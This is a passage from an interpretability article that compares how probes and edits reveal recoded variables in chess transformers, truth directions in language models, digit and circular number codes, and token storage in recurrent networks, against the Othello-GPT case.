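Othello-GPT is a small network trained on one game, so its player-relative coding could be specific to Othello. Researchers have also changed the encoded variable, or proposed a different kind of code, for networks trained on chess, ordinary text and a simple memory task. In some of these cases the new variable has its own direction, as "mine" does, but in others it requires a plane or a larger subspace, which is a different claim from having a single direction.

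### Chess

In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers to predict the next character in chess games written in the usual notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without giving them the board state. Karvonen then used linear probes to sort each of the 64 squares into 13 classes: empty, or one of the six kinds of piece in either colour.

A probe trained on every move classified 86% of squares correctly when the labels were "white" and "black". When they were "my piece" and "their piece", accuracy was 98.0% to 99.2% for three trained networks and about 71% for networks with random weights. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) later reported 99.6% for a 16-layer network, 99.1% for an 8-layer one, and about 75% for ones with random weights.

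Karvonen took the player-relative labels from Nanda and colleagues before probing, so he did not find them by trying many label sets on chess. But his improvement came from splitting the data by turn, not from changing the labels. The white/black probe had to work on both players' turns, while the player-relative version used one set of probes for positions with White to move and another for positions with Black to move. When White is to move, "mine" and "white" are the same label. In Othello, Nanda and colleagues had instead fitted a single probe with player-relative labels to both players' turns.

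Karvonen doesn't report whether the two sets of probes use opposite directions for "white", as Nanda's did in Othello. That comparison would be especially useful here because the two sets read activations at different characters, a full stop before White's moves and a space before Black's, and the network might encode the board in unrelated ways at each.

The 86% is also harder to interpret than the 75% in Othello. An Othello disc on a given square is about equally likely to be black or white, but chess pieces start on their own side, so a piece on A1 is usually white. A linear probe can learn these tendencies as constants, without reading colour from the activations.

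Karvonen guesses that the network learns one "program" for choosing moves and reuses it for both players. The rules of chess fit this guess less neatly than the rules of Othello do. If every piece changes colour and the other player moves, knights, bishops, rooks and queens have the same moves as before. But pawns would have to move the other way, and the kings would be at the wrong ends of the board for castling, so the legal moves correspond only if the board is also flipped from top to bottom. If this symmetry shapes the network's encoding, the direction for "my knight on F3" should be similar on both players' turns, while the direction for "my pawn on C2" might not be. Researchers could check this by comparing the two sets of probes piece by piece.

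Karvonen also edited the network's representation of the board. In 5,000 positions, he picked a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. He checked whether the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece. For the 16-layer network, 92.0% of moves were legal, compared with 40.5% without the edit. In the 8-layer network, editing one middle layer gave 85.5%, but editing only the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly better than the 41.0% with no edit.

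So the network uses the information the probes decode, but these edits can't show whether it stores a piece as "mine" or as "white", because removing the piece is the same change in either coding. A more informative test would take the direction for "my knight" from White's turns and subtract it on Black's turns. If the coding is player-relative, this should remove a black knight.

Karvonen and colleagues later summarised the chess result as showing that linear probes were "only successful" with player-relative labels. Newer work doesn't support such a strong claim. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess transformers and probed the last layer of each, using white and black labels on both players' turns. On the six networks trained with standard next-token prediction, the probes classified between 84% and 97% of squares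 correctly. Counting only squares that held a piece or that the probe classified as occupied, accuracy was between 60% and 92%. Probe accuracy was higher for networks trained on more games of the same kind.

Balogh and Jelasity call their accuracies comparable to Karvonen's, which is generous for these six networks because an error of 3% is more than seven times Karvonen's best. Still, 97% is well above 86%. Their networks were larger than Karvonen's and used a different notation, which gives each move's starting and finishing squares. A player-relative probe of the same networks would show how much of the remaining error comes from the coding.

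They also trained some networks and probes together, rewarding the networks for making the white/black labels easy to read. With enough games, the probes got at least 99.9% of squares right. The share of legal moves barely changed (from 99.86% to 99.85% for the largest set of random games). A transformer can therefore store absolute colours linearly and still play legal moves almost as often. If Othello-GPT stores no such code, that is probably because its training didn't reward one.

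Balogh and Jelasity doubt that the decoded boards affect the networks' moves. They had an opponent choose legal moves that made the probe as inaccurate as possible, to see whether the network would then play illegally. Against the standard network trained on 10 million random games, this opponent succeeded in 54% of games, compared with 67% for one playing at random and 97% for one that looked directly for moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. They also found that the change in the activations that would most improve the probe was almost at right angles to the one that would most improve the move prediction.

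The apparent conflict with Karvonen's edits may arise because the probes read only the last layer, after which the network just turns activations into move scores. Karvonen's own last-layer edit also failed. The experiment doesn't test player-relative coding either, because the probes classified pieces as white or black, and a network that chose its moves using "mine" and "yours" might not use a white/black code even if it had one.

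### Truth and the word "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, recount how negated sentences, such as "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'", cast doubt on the idea that language models represent truth. Azaria and Mitchell had trained a nonlinear probe to tell true sentences from false ones, using only affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on negated ones, and concluded that it had learned something that merely correlated with truth in its training data. Marks and Tegmark saw the same failure in linear probes trained only on affirmative sentences. When they trained a linear probe on both affirmative and negated sentences, it worked on new topics.

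To explain this, Bürger and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of each sentence, for six topics with affirmative and negated versions of each. Their main results come from layer 12 of the language model LLaMA3-8B. Let τ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. They approximated the activation vector x as

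x ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the dataset's average activation, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose meaning reverses in negated sentences. The product τ × p is +1 when the sentence would be true with any "not" removed. For the sentence about "dos", τ is +1 and p is −1, so the product is −1.

The Othello result fits the same formula. If τ is a disc's colour and p is whose turn it is, their product is ownership, and t_P is the direction for "mine". In Othello the first term is missing or nearly missing, because the direction for "black" on Black's turns reverses on White's turns. In the language model both terms are present. Bürger and colleagues measured how well t_G separates true from false sentences by AUROC, the probability that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one. Random ordering gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed order gives 0.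 With both kinds of sentence included, t_G scored 0.98.

Truth therefore didn't need a new definition. The earlier probes used the right label but too narrow a set of examples. Bürger and colleagues added a second variable that had been mixed up with truth.

The formula alone is not evidence for this. If true and false sentences differ by a vector t_A when affirmative and by t_N when negated (each vector being half the difference between the two averages), one can always set

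t_G = (t_A + t_N)/2 and t_P = (t_A − t_N)/2

and the formula will fit both averages exactly. The evidence comes from data that played no part in the fitting. Bürger and colleagues left out one topic at a time and learned the two directions from the others. On the missing topic, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 for both kinds of sentence, while t_P was close to 1 for affirmative sentences and close to 0 for negated ones. This is the reversal that the chess experiments didn't check. They also found that t_G worked on German sentences and on sentences joined by "and" or "or", and that similar pairs of directions existed in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families.

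The formula can also explain why later studies disagree about negation. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences tends to find t_A = t_G + t_P. In negated sentences, the difference between true and false lies along t_G − t_P. How well the probe carries over depends on the inner product of these two vectors:

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe should still rank true sentences above false ones. If the two are equally long, it should do no better than chance, and if t_P is longer, it should get the order backwards. (Real probes also take account of noise, so this is only approximate.)

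A probe's performance can vary between layers of the same network. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple affirmative statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, so they were wrong almost every time. They generalised well in the middle layers. One explanation is that early layers mainly encode whether the words of the claim belong together, as "Bhopal" and "India" do, and later layers account for "not".

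If so, the early layers resemble Othello-GPT. A single direction there almost perfectly tracks whether a statement is true with any "not" removed, and a researcher who insisted on "true" as the variable would see the direction reverse on negated statements. The middle layers contain the result of multiplying by p, and Othello-GPT doesn't seem to do this multiplication for disc colour. The comparison is incomplete because a probe trained on both kinds of statement might also find a weaker code for truth in the early layers.

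Other results fit the idea that the answer depends on the model and the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposes that generalisation across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. It tests this on models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B and counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a lenient criterion roughly equivalent to asking whether t_G is longer than t_P. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), negating the statements did not change the AUROC of linear or nonlinear probes, but it lowered the score of a method based on the model's output.

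In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), Bürger, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues later studied another context that matters besides negation, in which a language model plays a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 answers from three models and tested eight probes from earlier work. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. If a test mixes answers from different characters, a probe can do well by detecting the character, and keeping the character fixed removes that clue.

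One could easily propose another recoding, from "true" to "true according to the speaker", by analogy with "mine". If that recoding is right, a probe for truth should have an AUROC near 0 where the character's beliefs are the opposite of the facts. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the probe no longer tracked either truth or belief, and the new label would not help.

One can also repair the claim in this way only so many times. If every context had its own truth direction, the formula would fit any set of averages. Bürger and colleagues avoid this as long as their two directions also work for kinds of sentences they did not use to find those directions.

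### Numbers and their digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that a number's digits were easier to decode than its value, which looks like an obvious variable to probe for. They had a reason for trying digits that was independent of any probe's accuracy. Models' wrong answers to numerical problems tended to have errors in individual digits instead of clustering around the right value.

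No context is involved in this recoding, since the digits determine the value and the value determines the digits. The puzzle is how a linear probe could read one and not the other, because the value is itself a weighted sum of the digits. For a three-digit number with digits a, b and c,

n = 100a + 10b + c

If each digit had a direction along which the activation grew steadily from 0 to 9, a linear probe could add the three readings and get the value. So if the digits are easy to decode but the value is hard to decode, the network doesn't store the digits as quantities.

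Levy and Geva describe the code for each digit as circular, which resolves the puzzle. If the ten digits are evenly spaced around a circle, a linear probe can identify each one but can't read it as a quantity, as with the weekdays. The best weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates captures only about 63% of the variation in the digit, and the same percentage holds for the number's value. For numbers spread evenly from 0 to 999, the typical error is about 175, compared with 289 for always guessing the average.

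The change of variable therefore explains why the probe for value failed, and the pattern of wrong answers independently supports the change. But each of the new variables, the digits, occupies a plane rather than a single direction.

### Circles and spirals

Engels and colleagues' circles for weekdays and months raise the same question in a simpler form. If the days are numbered k = 0 to 6, their positions are

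(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

A linear probe can read each coordinate as a quantity, so we could replace "day of the week" with these two coordinates and say the network represents two features, each with its own direction.

One reason to think that this replaces the original claim is that the choice of axes is arbitrary. Rotating them through any angle gives two new coordinates that a linear probe can read equally well, and nothing about weekdays favours one pair. "Mine" isn't arbitrary in this way, because mixing it with another variable gives something with no role in the rules of Othello.

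The sine and cosine coordinates for the days of the week also can't vary separately. With Sunday at angle zero, no two days have the same sine, so changing only the cosine moves the activation off the set of seven days. In Othello, by contrast, researchers can change who owns one disc, leave everything else alone, and get a board that makes sense.

Finally, calculations with days use both coordinates at once. Going forward by an angle δ from the current angle θ gives

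cos(θ + δ) = cos θ cos δ − sin θ sin δ

so even the new cosine depends on the old sine. A network that counts forward from Monday has to treat the plane as a unit.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) separate two claims within the linear representation hypothesis: that features are directions, and that each feature has one dimension. The circular features reported by Engels and colleagues are evidence against the second claim. Csordás and colleagues add that Olah considers the first more important. On that view the hypothesis survives, but "a direction" now means "a subspace with directions in it".

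The weaker claim still has content if it specifies the number of dimensions. Seven unrelated points normally need six dimensions, so finding seven days in a plane, in the right order, is a substantial discovery. Without a limit on dimensions, the claim is very weak, because any variable with K possible values can be rewritten as K yes-or-no variables, and a linear probe can read all of them if the values are represented by K points in general position in K − 1 dimensions.

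Spirals combine a direction with circles. Lee and colleagues list Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA3 8B represent numbers this way in two-digit addition. With a single circle, a spiral has the form

x ≈ μ + n d + cos(2πn/T) a + sin(2πn/T) b

where n is the number, T is the length of one cycle, and d, a and b are directions. If T is 10, then 37 and 47 have the same angle and differ only along d, while 37 and 38 are next to each other on the spiral. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) used several cycles at once, including 10 and 100.

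Here the original variable keeps its direction, d, and the recoding adds planes for the cycles. This could still be consistent with Levy and Geva's difficulty in decoding value if the direction for value is noisy. A probe could then place a number near 40 but not distinguish 37 from 38, and the circle for the last digit would supply the missing detail.

Lee and colleagues also count spirals, including a spiral arrangement of the periodic table in LLaMA3 70B, as counterexamples to the strong form. The spirals would not be counterexamples if a feature were allowed to occupy a small subspace whose dimension is stated in advance.

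### Tokens stored by size

Csordás and colleagues studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single vector of activations, the hidden state. The networks received up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30, followed by a marker, and then had to repeat the tokens in order. The hidden state at the end of the input therefore had to encode the whole sequence. Networks with between 48 and 1,024 numbers in the hidden state all repeated at least 95% of sequences exactly.

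The researchers tested three descriptions of the hidden state by trying to change the stored sequence. The first was that each position has its own linear subspace, which holds the token at that position. To test this, they learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned the rotated dimensions to positions. They then replaced some positions' dimensions with those from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated exactly the intended mixture of the two sequences.

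This worked only in the larger networks, so they changed the variable from single tokens to pairs of neighbouring tokens. The pairs had a plausible use. While repeating the sequence, the network receives its previous output as input, and it could look for the stored pair that begins with that token and then output the second member. (This alone would be ambiguous when a token occurs twice, so the network must also use something else.)

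The third description came from the networks' gates, which control how much of the hidden state each new token overwrites. In a large network, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which left each position with its own dimensions. In a network of size 64, all the gates closed gradually together. Csordás and colleagues inferred that every token goes into the same dimensions, but later tokens are stored at a smaller magnitude. They call this an onion representation, because the network has to remove the largest stored token, like an outer layer, before it can read the next.

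To test it, they replaced the token at position j by adding

s_j ⊙ (e(new token) − e(old token))

to the hidden state. Here e(v) is a learned vector for token v, s_j is a learned scale for position j, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. The table gives the percentage of successful edits for each network size.

| Variable changed | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
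| Single tokens, linear subspaces | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Token pairs, linear subspaces | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Single tokens, by size | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

At size 256, changing the variable to pairs raised the success rate from 18% to 97%. This recoding is much like the one in Othello, and an edit supports it. The comparison slightly favours pairs, because the researchers changed only one token at a time in the pair test but about half of the tokens at once in the single-token test. The claim about pairs is also weaker, since any network with a subspace for every token passes the pair test.

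At sizes 48 and 64, neither linear description worked. The search method doesn't seem to be the problem, because it found linear codes in networks of the same sizes that didn't receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. This result also complicates Csordás and colleagues' explanation that 64 dimensions are too few for about 300 combinations of token and position. The feedback seems to matter because it lets a network remove each token after producing it.

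The edits by size are less conclusive than the table suggests. They succeed even in the largest networks, which do have separate subspaces, so a successful edit doesn't identify the code by itself. The researchers also trained the token vectors and scales to make the edits work, but success fell to 21% when they held constant the parameters that let the scale adapt to the position. The probe results are also consistent with the gates. In networks of size 64, neither a linear nor an ordinary nonlinear probe could recover the sequence from the hidden state, but a probe designed to remove the tokens one at a time was about 98% accurate. Two hidden units are enough to convert ownership into colour in Othello, whereas a probe here may need up to nine steps, each depending on the one before.

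Could another variable make the smallest networks linear after all? Suppose, for simplicity, that s_j is a single number for each position. The hidden state is then

h = s₁e(i₁) + s₂e(i₂) + …

where i₁ is the first token, i₂ the second, and so on. This has the form that Elhage and colleagues require, a sum of scaled vectors, but the vectors for one token at two positions point the same way. No linear probe can separate them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's distinction applies here in an extreme form, since the code is linear to write and impossible to read linearly.

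Grouping the sum by token gives

h = Σᵥ zᵥ e(v)

where zᵥ is the sum of the scales of all the positions where token v occurs. There are only 30 of these totals, so even a 48-dimensional hidden state has room for a separate direction for each. A linear probe could then read every total. If the scales are 1, 1/3 and 1/9, for example, the sequence "a c c" gives totals of 1 for "a" and 4/9 for "c". The largest total belongs to the token that the network should output first, and this remains true for any sequence as long as each scale is less than half the one before.

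These totals are a better candidate than a variable invented to match a random direction. They have a short definition and would be useful to the network's output layer, which picks the token with the highest score. They can also be tested, since a linear probe should be able to read them from the small networks. Csordás and colleagues' probes tested for the token at each position, so their failure doesn't count against the totals. But the real networks may not fit the simplified formula, because the learned scales can differ from one dimension to another.

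Even if the prediction succeeded, it wouldn't rescue the original claim. Working out the third token from the totals still requires finding the largest, subtracting its contribution and repeating. The recoding would show that the network stores a linear summary of the sequence, but a linear probe still couldn't read the token at a given position. If "the third token is c" counts as a feature, it remains a counterexample to the strong form.

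### From discovery to counterexample

The evidence for recoding is stronger in Othello than in any of these cases, because researchers fitted one set of player-relative directions to both players' turns and then used those directions to change how the model represented individual discs. The table orders the other cases from the clearest discovery to the clearest counterexample.

| Case | Original variable | Replacement or addition | What the code needs |
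|---|---|---|---|
| Negated sentences | Truth | Truth with any "not" removed | One direction for each |
| Recurrent networks of size 256 | Token at each position | Pair of neighbouring tokens | A subspace for each pair |
| Chess | White or black piece | My piece or yours | One direction for each piece on each square |
| Numbers in text | Value | Base-10 digits | A plane for each digit |
| Days and months | Place in the cycle | Cosine and sine | A plane |
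| Recurrent networks of sizes 48 and 64 | Token at each position | None that has worked | Different sizes along shared directions |

Negation ranks first because the added variable explains a failure, predicts when it should reverse, and holds up on topics not used to find it. The problem with personas limits what we can call "truth", but it doesn't undo the negation finding. Token pairs rank second because researchers compared them with single tokens in the same networks and checked the outputs. They rank below negation because they were a second attempt, and the test was easier than the first.

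Karvonen chose the chess labels in advance and his edits worked, but chess does not rank higher because neither the probes nor the edits distinguish "mine" from "white" within one player's turns, and Balogh and Jelasity's probes did fairly well without player-relative labels. Fitting one player-relative probe to both players' turns could move chess to the top of the list.

Digits are a stronger case than weekdays because a number's value and its digits are different variables, and the models' mistakes gave a reason to prefer the digits before anyone looked for a circle. For weekdays, the cosine and sine only describe where the days lie on the circle. Both codes occupy a plane, so both cases support only the revised form of the hypothesis.

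The small recurrent networks come last because Csordás and colleagues tried a reasonable recoding that failed in them, though it succeeded in larger networks. They also had a nonlinear description that worked, and a control showing that their method could find linear codes in networks of that size. The counterexample is narrow because they found the nonlinear code only in their smallest networks, on a task that suits reading a sequence in order, and did not test for it in transformers.
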